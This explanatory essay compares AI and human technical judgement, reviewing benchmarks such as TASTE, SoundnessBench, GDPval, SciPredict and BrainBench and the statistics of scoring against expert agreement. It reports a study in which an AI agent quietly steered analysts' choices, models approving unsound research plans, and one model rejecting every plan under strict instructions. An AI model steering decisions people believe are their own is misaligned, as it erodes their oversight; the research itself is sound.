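# Does AI judgement in technical domains exceed human judgement, and how can the two be compared?

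## What it would mean for AI to have better technical judgement than people

Technical judgement is the ability to make choices or evaluations in a technical field before anyone knows the right answer. Researchers use it to pick the next experiment, and engineers use it to decide whether a design will hold or whether a colleague's change to a program is safe to accept. Until recently only people did this work, but large language models, the AI systems behind products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, now do some of it. They often work as agents, running programs, reading the results and going on to the next step without a person typing each instruction.

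Whether models judge better than human experts is a separate question from whether they can do the work. Execution, the carrying out of a task once somebody has decided what to do, has improved very fast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that the developer of Claude published in June 2026, the Claude Opus 3 model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. (Both figures assume that the model succeeds about half the time.)

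There is reason to expect AI's judgement to lag behind its execution, perhaps by a wide margin. Much of the gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and success in choosing a new research direction is both.

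### Judgement and execution

Anthropic describes how the work of its own staff changes as they advance. A newcomer gets an instruction to fix a broken export button, and has to find the fault, write the repair and run the tests. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter, which might mean dropping the export button.

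Even the small repair ends in a judgement. In many projects, whoever wrote the fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others review before it goes in. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, then accepts or refuses it. Tests can show that the button works again, but they help much less in judging whether the next engineer will be able to understand the new code and build on it. Anthropic counts both qualities as part of "good code". It says the evidence that Claude's code works is clear, but its staff have not reached full consensus on how the rest of the code's quality compares with human work.

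Research also involves both choosing a goal and carrying it out. Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of these speedups depends on how slow the starting code was, but Mythos Preview's result is still far above the researcher's on the same task. The task measures only execution, because someone else had already chosen speed as the goal and decided how to measure it.

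The line is blurrier than these examples suggest, because execution involves many small judgements. A model that speeds up code has to decide which rewrite to try next. In another project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents exercised some kinds of judgement and had no chance to exercise others.

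### Four kinds of judgement

*Predicting an outcome* means saying in advance what an experiment will find or what a change will do. A researcher who can tell that a new mix of training data won't help doesn't need to try it. Predictions are also the easiest judgements to score, since someone can run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction.

*Choosing between options* covers decisions such as which proposal to fund or which experiment to run first. These decisions are harder to score because usually nobody finds out what the rejected option would have achieved.

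*Evaluating finished work* includes a maintainer's review of a pull request and a referee's review of a paper. Sometimes it later becomes clear whether the evaluation was right, as when accepted code crashes, but often it never does. According to Newsroom America, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had models score philosophical arguments as one of its judgement-heavy tasks, and the models fell short of human performance.

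*Deciding which problem to pursue* comes before the other three. Its feedback is the slowest, often taking years, and the result depends on many things besides the decision.

Researchers often speak of "research taste", a term that covers several items on this list. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Because the term combines these abilities, researchers can easily test one and report a finding about all of them.

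### The four parts of a complete claim

The claim that AI has better judgement than people therefore can't be checked until the person making it specifies which kind of judgement they mean, which people AI is being compared with, under what conditions, and by what measure.

A study compares the AI's score with a human baseline, which is the score that a particular person or group reaches under stated conditions. The baseline might come from ordinary practitioners, the best of several specialists or one famous scholar, and a model can score above one of these baselines and below another.

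Conditions include time, tools, information and money. For a model, they also include reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A comparison therefore needs to specify this setting as well as the model's name. Jaffe and Sherburn, for instance, found that the same model made better research decisions as they raised its reasoning effort.

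The yardstick is whatever a study treats as the right answer. It can be a measured result, a later outcome or the opinion of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, used expert opinion to score models that chose between research proposals. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare many models. Its design settles all four parts, but headlines about benchmarks tend to leave out three of them.

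Here are two ways to complete the claim for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Part of the claim | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Which judgement | Designing experiments on a given AI research problem and interpreting the results | Deciding what a new test of AI systems should measure |
| Better than whom | The best human attempt at each task | The researchers at METR |
| Under what conditions | Equal computing budgets, a separate agent to write the code, highest reasoning effort | An open-ended brief with no automatic score |
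| By what yardstick | The computing needed to reach a given test score | METR researchers' opinion of how useful the test is |

Version A is plausible and close to what Jaffe and Sherburn found, but Version B is not plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is quick progress, but it is still well short of outperforming people who design evaluations for a living.

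Versions A and B differ in every row, so comparing them cannot show which row made the difference. An experiment from political science comes closer, because it changes only the judgement in question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI graders then compared each proposal, without knowing its origin, with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist James Snyder. They judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question and which proposal would teach more about something important.

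Graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's on design only 9% of the time, but almost all the frontier models released from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder on design. Those models mostly still lost on the value of the question. So a typical leading model of 2026 was better than Snyder at designing a study but not at choosing what to study, with the same graders judging the same proposals in both comparisons.

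Both halves of the result need careful interpretation. The comparison was with shortened papers, many of them decades old, and beating those is different from beating what Snyder could write today. The verdict on the questions is even less certain, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Given that disagreement, Hall and Myers leave open two explanations: the models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, or "quality" in a research question may be too vague a standard for anyone to meet.

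Claims that people have better judgement need the same four parts. In 2026, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried out AI tools while designing, building and testing a jet engine. MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) includes the verdict that AI can speed such work up substantially but that "engineering judgment remains the decisive differentiator". That may well be right, but the sentence alone doesn't specify whether the judgement is an undergraduate's or a veteran's, or whether it lies in predicting that a part will fail or in deciding what to build.

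### Why the answer matters

How the judgement of models compares with that of people affects what people should delegate. If models are better at execution and people are better at choosing problems, the obvious arrangement is for people to set the direction and delegate the rest. Anthropic has moved a long way towards this arrangement. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase as of May 2026, and Anthropic says human review of that code has become a bottleneck.

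How to handle the bottleneck depends on whether people or models are better reviewers. Requiring human approval slows the work and catches little if a model is the better reviewer, but dropping that requirement when people are better lets faults through at a rate no human team could have produced. Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to read every proposed change. A retrospective analysis suggested that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, bugs that very good engineers had missed. It would also have missed the rest, which is a reason to keep both human and automated review until someone has measured what each one misses.

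The person assigned a decision may also not be the one who in fact makes it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter". Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 professional analysts, each of whom analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended a policy. Each of several decision points had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they had to justify their choices.

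Both options were defensible, so the trial is not evidence that the agent judged better or worse than the analysts. It does show how an organisation can delegate judgement without deciding to, and before it knows whether it should.

### The disagreement

In June 2026 Anthropic said that people still have an advantage, "for now", in research taste and judgement, including picking the problems worth solving, telling trustworthy results from doubtful ones and recognising when an approach has failed. The company sells Claude, so its admission of a weakness deserves some weight. It was less sure that the weakness would last. Taste might be an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes, or it might be something that more data and computing cannot supply. Anthropic also argued that this question matters less than it seems to, because most progress in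 AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart.

Anthropic's later assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5.1, was similar in tone. Anthropic wrote that, on automated AI research, the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This comparison covers the whole job, including execution. It also supports a finding of low risk in a document written for a release, so here the company has an incentive to understate the model's ability.

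Some tests since June put AI ahead on parts of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's is the clearest case in a technical field, while Baig and colleagues found models still behind researchers at judging proposals. The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every contestant the problem to work on, so their test did not measure the first item on Anthropic's list, choosing which problems matter. Their findings partly support Anthropic on the other two items. The best model needed less computing than the experts to reach the same scores, but models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant, and Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely abandoned an idea midway through an experiment.

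## Scoring judgement by agreement with experts

Nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have achieved, so researchers usually score an AI's decisions on proposals against expert opinion. They collect experts' verdicts, treat them as correct and count how often the AI matches them.

Scoring an AI by its agreement with experts makes it harder to detect judgement better than theirs, which is the result people most want to test for. If the expert is right by definition, the AI loses a point whenever its judgement is better than the expert's. This seems to rule out that result in advance, but simple arithmetic shows that the problem is only partial.

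### What agreement can reveal

Suppose every item is a choice between two options, one of which really is better, and each expert picks the better one with probability *p*. Suppose also that experts err independently, so that one expert's mistake on an item gives no hint about whether the next expert will make it too. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

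*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An AI that is right with probability *q*, and errs independently of the experts, agrees with any one of them at the rate

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If errors are independent and each question has two possible answers, experts who are right 80% of the time agree with each other on 68% of items, while an AI that is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74%. More generally, if experts are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, the difference between these two agreement rates is (*q* − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is positive exactly when *q* is larger than *p*, provided that the experts do better than a coin flip. Under these conditions, an AI that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other is a better judge than they are, and showing this doesn't require an answer key.

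The formulas also imply that even a perfect AI would agree with these experts only 80% of the time, because the experts are wrong the other 20%. An agreement score therefore means little unless it is compared with how often the experts agree with each other.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this comparison into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They set aside one human annotator at a time and test whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. The test requires at least three annotators and allows the model to do slightly worse than a person because it costs less. Passing is a reason to let the model replace an annotator, but it does not prove that the model is better.

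All of this depends on experts making independent errors, but experts in one field tend to read the same papers and learn the same rules of thumb. Suppose one shared mistaken belief makes all of them wrong on 15% of items, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the rest.

| Items | Share of all items | Two experts agree | A perfect judge agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the shared error | 15% | 100% | 0% |
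| All others | 85% | 82% | 90% |
| Total | 100% | 85% | 77% |

The perfect judge now appears worse than the experts, even though its judgement is better. A model that shared the experts' mistaken belief, and was otherwise exactly as good as they are, would agree with them 85% of the time and score higher than the perfect judge. This is a problem when testing language models, which learn largely from what people have written and may pick up the same mistaken beliefs.

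Agreement alone therefore doesn't show how good a judge is, because a judge can match the experts by sharing their mistakes or differ from them through unusual insight. Telling these cases from ordinary good and bad judgement takes evidence about how the judges went wrong, so the details of the studies matter more than their headline percentages.

### TASTE and its human baseline

Baig and colleagues took unusual care over the expert opinions in TASTE, their test of whether models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows in an Anthropic training programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. It then drafted three new proposals for each of 45 questions, including some that Baig and colleagues wrote themselves. Because AI wrote all 135 of these new proposals, TASTE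 offers no direct evidence about judging human ideas.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1, for a typical chatbot idea, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

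Two researchers who ranked the same pair of proposals alone agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, researchers who had been in different discussions agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only for verdicts that a researcher had both discussed and marked as strongly confident. Maintainers also often disagree about which code to accept.

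Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from those confident verdicts. They kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and they used each proposal at most ten times, which left 92 pairs. The confident researcher's preference counted as the right answer, and one person supplied about 40% of these answers.

The human baseline of 77% is partly simulated. Most of the pairs join proposals written for different questions, and often only the researcher who set the answer had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with that person, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. The two scores for a pair could come from different researchers. The estimate covers 85 pairs, since the other seven ended in ties. Baig and colleagues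 also give a more conventional figure of 83%, from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, but only at its highest reasoning effort. At low effort it scored 48%. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, which is hard to tell from guessing on so few pairs.

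Baig and colleagues traced part of the models' difficulty to two faults, one of which is sensitivity to order. Swapping the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models that shifted most tended to score worst, even though the scoring averaged over both orders.

The other fault is that models often judged how well a proposal answered its question when both proposals answered the same one, although the instructions told researchers and models alike to judge only the idea itself. On the 18 pairs of that kind, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, from about 29% to about 47%. The models then stopped systematically preferring the proposals that researchers disliked, but they did no better than chance.

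Fable 5's score varies a good deal with the choice of pairs:

| Pairs in TASTE | Number | Researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 77% | 60% |
| Written for different questions | 74 | 76% | 69% with the questions shown, 61% hidden |
| Written for the same question | 18 | 82% | 31% with the question shown, 47% hidden |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | about 70% | 62% |

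Four proposals each appear ten times, and without them the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers shrinks from 17 points to about eight. That smaller gap, shown in the last row, deserves more attention than the headline figure.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents, but the two models scored only 51% and 48% on TASTE.

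### Does the gap in TASTE mean worse judgement?

One objection is that the study gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance to deliberate. Researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more for discussion. The models typically wrote hundreds or a few thousand tokens (word fragments) and worked only from the text they were given. A reviewer with real money to allocate would look up earlier work and take longer to decide. TASTE therefore compares first impressions. Fable 5 did better with extra effort, which is a reason to expect that at least one model's considered opinion would be better.

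The conditions were also unequal, because the researchers had talked to a colleague before they gave the scores behind the 77%, while the models worked alone. When the researchers judged alone, their verdicts agreed at close to chance. The finding is therefore only that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals, on pairs that one of those researchers found clear.

The models also faced a slightly different task. Their main instructions told them to predict how one particular researcher had scored the proposals, but they knew little about that researcher beyond a description of the whole group. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own preferences instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Because the ranking changed this much with the wording, it is not a reliable guide to which model has better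 judgement.

Worked examples can also raise a model's agreement score without teaching it anything about what makes a proposal good. Given samples of the researchers' past verdicts, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 59% to 66% agreement. But the explanations that models wrote in this condition often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a certain researcher tended to like.

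If all errors are independent, very little of the gap could come from errors that the researchers share. In that case, two judges' agreement exceeds 50% by twice the product of the amounts by which their accuracies exceed 50%. The researchers' agreement with each other exceeds 50% by 27 points, and Fable 5's agreement with them exceeds it by 10. Fable 5's advantage over guessing would therefore be a little more than a third of theirs, however noisy the labels are.

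A small proportion of shared errors can change the answer. If the researchers were all wrong on the same 14% of pairs and independently right 84% of the time on the rest, each would be right about 72% of the time overall, and two of them would agree on 77% of pairs, as in TASTE. A model that was also right 72% of the time, but whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on just 60%. Under these assumptions, Fable 5 would be as accurate as the researchers.

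Ten people from two neighbouring organisations could plausibly share that much error. But the models are known to change their answers depending on which proposal comes first, and to ignore instructions about what to judge. These ordinary mistakes are evidence against the idea that the models disagreed with the experts because their judgement was better. Models of mid-2026 were most likely worse than researchers at this task, though TASTE cannot show precisely by how much.

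Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models with whole research communities instead of individual experts. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in total, and scored each model by how closely its proposals matched what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the literature they cited and the ideas they stated. This measure doesn't depend on ten people's first impressions, but it gives no credit to a model that proposes something better than what the field went on to do.

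### SoundnessBench and the problem of the threshold

Experts might be a more reliable standard for judging whether a proposal's experiments could answer its question than for judging whether it is exciting, which is partly a matter of taste. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. From 35,209 submissions, they selected 1,099 on which the reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores. They left out papers with middling scores, so 641 of the selected papers had high soundness scores and 458 had low ones. An AI model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results.

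Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to classify the plans. With ordinary instructions, the models approved 74% of the plans that reviewers had marked as unsound and 92% of the sound ones, which Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. When told to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan.

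These figures reflect both how well a model can tell sound plans from unsound ones and how readily it approves plans. Averaging the share of sound plans approved with the share of unsound plans rejected partly separates the two, since random answers would average 50% however often they approved a plan. The models averaged 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, so the strict instructions changed how often the models approved plans but hardly changed how well they could tell sound plans from unsound ones. That weakness is a more serious problem than the 74% false-approval rate, much of which reflects a lenient threshold that a user can change.

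Some models did better on the same average. GPT-5.4 reached about 70% with the ordinary instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69% with the strict ones. Both models date from early 2026, and stronger successors have since come out.

The reviewers also had the advantage of having read the whole paper, and a plan looks worse to someone who knows that it produced muddled results. To check this, Ho and colleagues recruited 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Against these labels, the models wrongly approved 65% of the unsound plans. That is lower than 74% but still a majority, so the reviewers' hindsight can't explain most of the models' optimism. However, only one researcher judged each plan, so the study doesn't measure how often two people reading the same plan would agree. Without that rate, the formulas above can't be used to calculate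 how far the models fall short of people.

A model may have seen published verdicts in its training data, in which case it would be reproducing the experts' judgement rather than reaching the same one independently. Ho and colleagues found that the optimism persisted on a subset of papers with less risk of this. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid expert reviewers. After a first round on 59 papers with published evaluations, they planned to avoid the problem by using papers whose human evaluations were not yet public.

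### Blind comparison of finished work

Researchers can show experts two pieces of work, one by a person and one by an AI, and ask which is better without saying who made which. Unlike checking whether an AI's verdict matches an expert's, this method can show that the AI does better than the experts, because an expert can often recognise work that is better than anything they could have produced. Hall and Myers's graders did so when they preferred AI study designs to those of a famous political economist.

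In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied the method to realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote and completed the tasks, and others from the same occupation compared their work with models' work without knowing which was which. In the first round, in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% on the same measure for GPT-5.2.

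GDPval is mainly a test of execution. A legal brief or a spreadsheet reflects judgements about what to include, but a grader may prefer one for its layout. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it was a mistake to choose GDPval's occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. A high win rate also doesn't mean that an employer would accept the work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

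Blind comparison becomes harder to interpret when human and AI graders disagree. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had a graduate student or postdoc write a one-page plan for each of eight research projects, and had three chatbots from mid-2025 plan the same projects. Four senior physicists scored all 32 plans without knowing their origin, and gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the same plans with the same rubric, and both rated the AI plans about one point higher.

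Liu and colleagues treat that extra point as a bias towards AI writing, and they may be right. The comparison was hardly blind for the two AI graders, which correctly identified the origin of every plan. It wasn't entirely blind for the physicists either, who guessed correctly for 72% of human plans and 79% of AI plans. But the AI graders may instead have applied the rubric more literally than the physicists did. The rubric gives points for precise lists of tools and for attention to risks, and the graders noticed that AI plans tended to include long tool lists and a standard step on risk. Nobody carried out the 32 plans to see which would have worked, so we can't tell from the scores whether the AI graders were biased or just strict.

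### When the AI may be right and the experts wrong

Agreement scoring counts every case where the AI and the expert disagree as an error by the AI. The alternative is to investigate each disagreement until some fact settles it.

This is efficient because, on two-way choices, only the cases where the AI and the expert disagree show who is better. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their scores change by the same amount. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on average on 26 items in 100. The AI is right on 18 of these and the expert on eight. The difference of ten equals the difference in their accuracy, and it would be the same if their errors were not independent. In the example of the shared error, a perfect judge disagrees with an expert on roughly 24 items in 100, and investigating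 those items reveals that the judge is right every time, which the agreement score had hidden.

When the AI and an expert disagree, the investigators need a fact to settle the case, from an experiment, a calculation or an earlier result that nobody had noticed. Asking more experts to vote would reintroduce the error that experts share, since they would side with their colleague. The investigators also should not know which verdict came from the AI.

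TASTE gives some idea of how often such a fact exists. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A careful reader with access to the literature could settle these quickly. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could settle many of those, though with more work. But 21% arose because the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease, or combined them differently, and no experiment can determine which weights to use. Disagreements between people and models may have a different mix of causes. Even so, investigators should expect to leave many cases unresolved, and the ones they can settle may not resemble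 the rest.

Investigating only the disagreements also misses the errors that the AI and the expert share. In the example above, both give the same wrong answer on two items in 100, so nobody checks those items. This does not affect which of them is better, but it makes both seem more accurate than they are. Checking a random sample of the agreed cases can reveal some of these errors.

Investigators can also look for checkable errors in a judge's reasons. If an AI rejects a plan because the plan's test data overlap with its training data, anyone can check whether they do. Ho and colleagues planted known flaws in research plans as one of their additional checks. Because the flaws are known in advance, scoring doesn't rely on an expert's overall opinion of the plan. But people can only plant mistakes they already understand, so this method can't show whether an AI can spot a flaw that the whole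 field has missed. Spotting flaws is also not enough to judge a plan, since a plan without flaws may still not be worth carrying out.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that people can tell when two judgements cannot both be correct, even if nobody can tell whether either one is. They found a chess engine that gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, and an AI judge that granted bail only after a felony was added to the defendant's record.

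The order effect in TASTE is a failure of the same kind. If a model prefers proposal A when A comes first and proposal B when B comes first, one of the answers must be wrong, whatever the experts think. Researchers could also check for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, or check whether a model's separate scores for two proposals match its choice between them. People would fail some of these tests too, so a fair comparison would give the same tests to people and models.

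Consistency is necessary for good judgement but far from sufficient. A judge who always chose the longer proposal would pass all of these tests without knowing anything about research.

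## Scoring predictions against what happened

Predictions can be scored against what happened rather than expert judgement, so an AI that disagrees with every expert gets full credit if it turns out to be right.

Researchers start with experiments whose results cannot be in the AI's training data. They either use papers published after that data was collected or run new experiments. They describe each experiment's setup and measurement but leave out the result. The AI and a group of experts get the same descriptions, predict each result and give a confidence level. The researchers then score both sets of predictions against what happened.

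### Accuracy, the Brier score and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. It depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so it means little without a comparison group. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Accuracy also ignores confidence. A judge who gives the eventual outcome a 51% chance gets the same credit as one who gives it 99%. The Brier score corrects this. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is

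(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the probability that the judge gave to one of the outcomes, and *o* is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average this over all the questions, and a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An answer given with 95% confidence costs 0.0025 if it is right and about 0.90 if it is wrong, so bluffing is expensive. Judges get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they really believe.

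Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a well-calibrated judge is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them are right. But even a perfectly calibrated judge may give no help in deciding which predictions to trust. Suppose an AI and an engineer each predict whether 100 proposed changes to a battery will make it last longer.

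| | AI | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on all 100 | 95% on 40, 50% on the other 60 |
| Right answers | 70 | 68 (38 of the 40 and 30 of the 60) |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Errors if the lab leaves 40 changes untested | about 12 | 2 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated, and the AI is slightly more accurate. But suppose the lab can test only 60 of the changes and has to rely on predictions for the other 40. If it uses the engineer's predictions, it can leave untested the 40 changes the engineer is most confident about and expect two errors. The AI is equally confident about every change, so the lab would have to choose 40 at random and expect 12 errors.

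The Brier score reflects this difference. If a judge is calibrated, an answer given with confidence *c* receives an average penalty of *c*(1 − *c*). The penalty is 0.21 at 70% confidence, 0.25 at 50% and less than 0.05 at 95%. Compared with giving 70% every time, the engineer therefore gains much more on the 40 confident answers than they lose on the 60 guesses.

### Experiments in the natural sciences

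An early claim that AI predicts results better than experts came from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. Models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. BrainGPT, a model with extra training on neuroscience, reached 86%. The models also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident.

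That is a wide gap, but spotting the real abstract is easier than predicting a result. Both versions state a finding, so a judge can pick the one that fits the method better or reads more like a genuine abstract. A scientist deciding which experiment to run next has no finished abstracts to compare. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider the task easy and note that even a small model, Llama-2-7B, scores above 80% after some training for it.

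*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) put its judges in a position closer to the scientist's. It uses 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. About 40% are multiple-choice. The rest require either a free-text answer or a number, which must fall within a range that experts set in advance. The study tested 15 models without web search. A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

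The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, at roughly 25%. On accuracy alone, the leading models of late 2025 were level with the experts or slightly ahead. The experts did much worse in chemistry (9%) than in biology (23%) or physics (26%).

But the experts were much better at telling which outcomes they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts and the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how far each outcome could be predicted without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave and however confident they said they were, and they often gave high confidence. The experts were like the engineer in the battery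 example. The models did worse than the AI in that example, whose stated confidence at least matched how often it was right.

The 80% figure must come from a minority of the questions. The experts averaged 20%, so if they were right at least 5% of the time in every other category, at most a fifth of their answers were in the category with 80% accuracy. A lab could still act on those answers, and the models had no comparable set of predictions. The models also did better on the questions that experts had rated as predictable, so a lab might benefit from asking people which outcomes are predictable before asking a model to predict them.

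When Sehwag and colleagues removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped for almost every model, so a format like BrainBench's can make a model's foresight look better than it is. Adding background facts chosen by experts to the description raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but background notes written by the models themselves usually lowered it.

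### Experiments in AI research

Wen and colleagues made the best-known early claim about AI research itself. Judges read about two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety training, and predicted which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, whose original training data ended in June 2024, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The test contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method that appeared after June 2024.

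For a human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and divided them among five topics. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per answer. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin flip, while the AI system was right 64.4% of the time. The best researcher on each topic, five in all, together scored 60.0%. That figure overstates their accuracy because they were selected using the same pairs they were scored on.

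The AI was right on 29 of the 45 pairs and the majority on 22, a lead that Wen and colleagues describe as large. If the two sides' errors were independent, they would disagree on about 23 pairs, with the AI right on 15 of those and the majority on eight. Two equally good judges would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the result is only suggestive. The comparison with the best researchers (29 against 27) is close to a tie.

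On the full set of 1,585 pairs, training raised GPT-4.1's score from about 51% to 77%. Wen and colleagues conclude that untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, do no better than random guessing. This slightly understates the models' performance, because they were shown each pair in both orders and conflicting answers were counted as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would have scored 25%, while people, who answered once, would have scored 50% by guessing.

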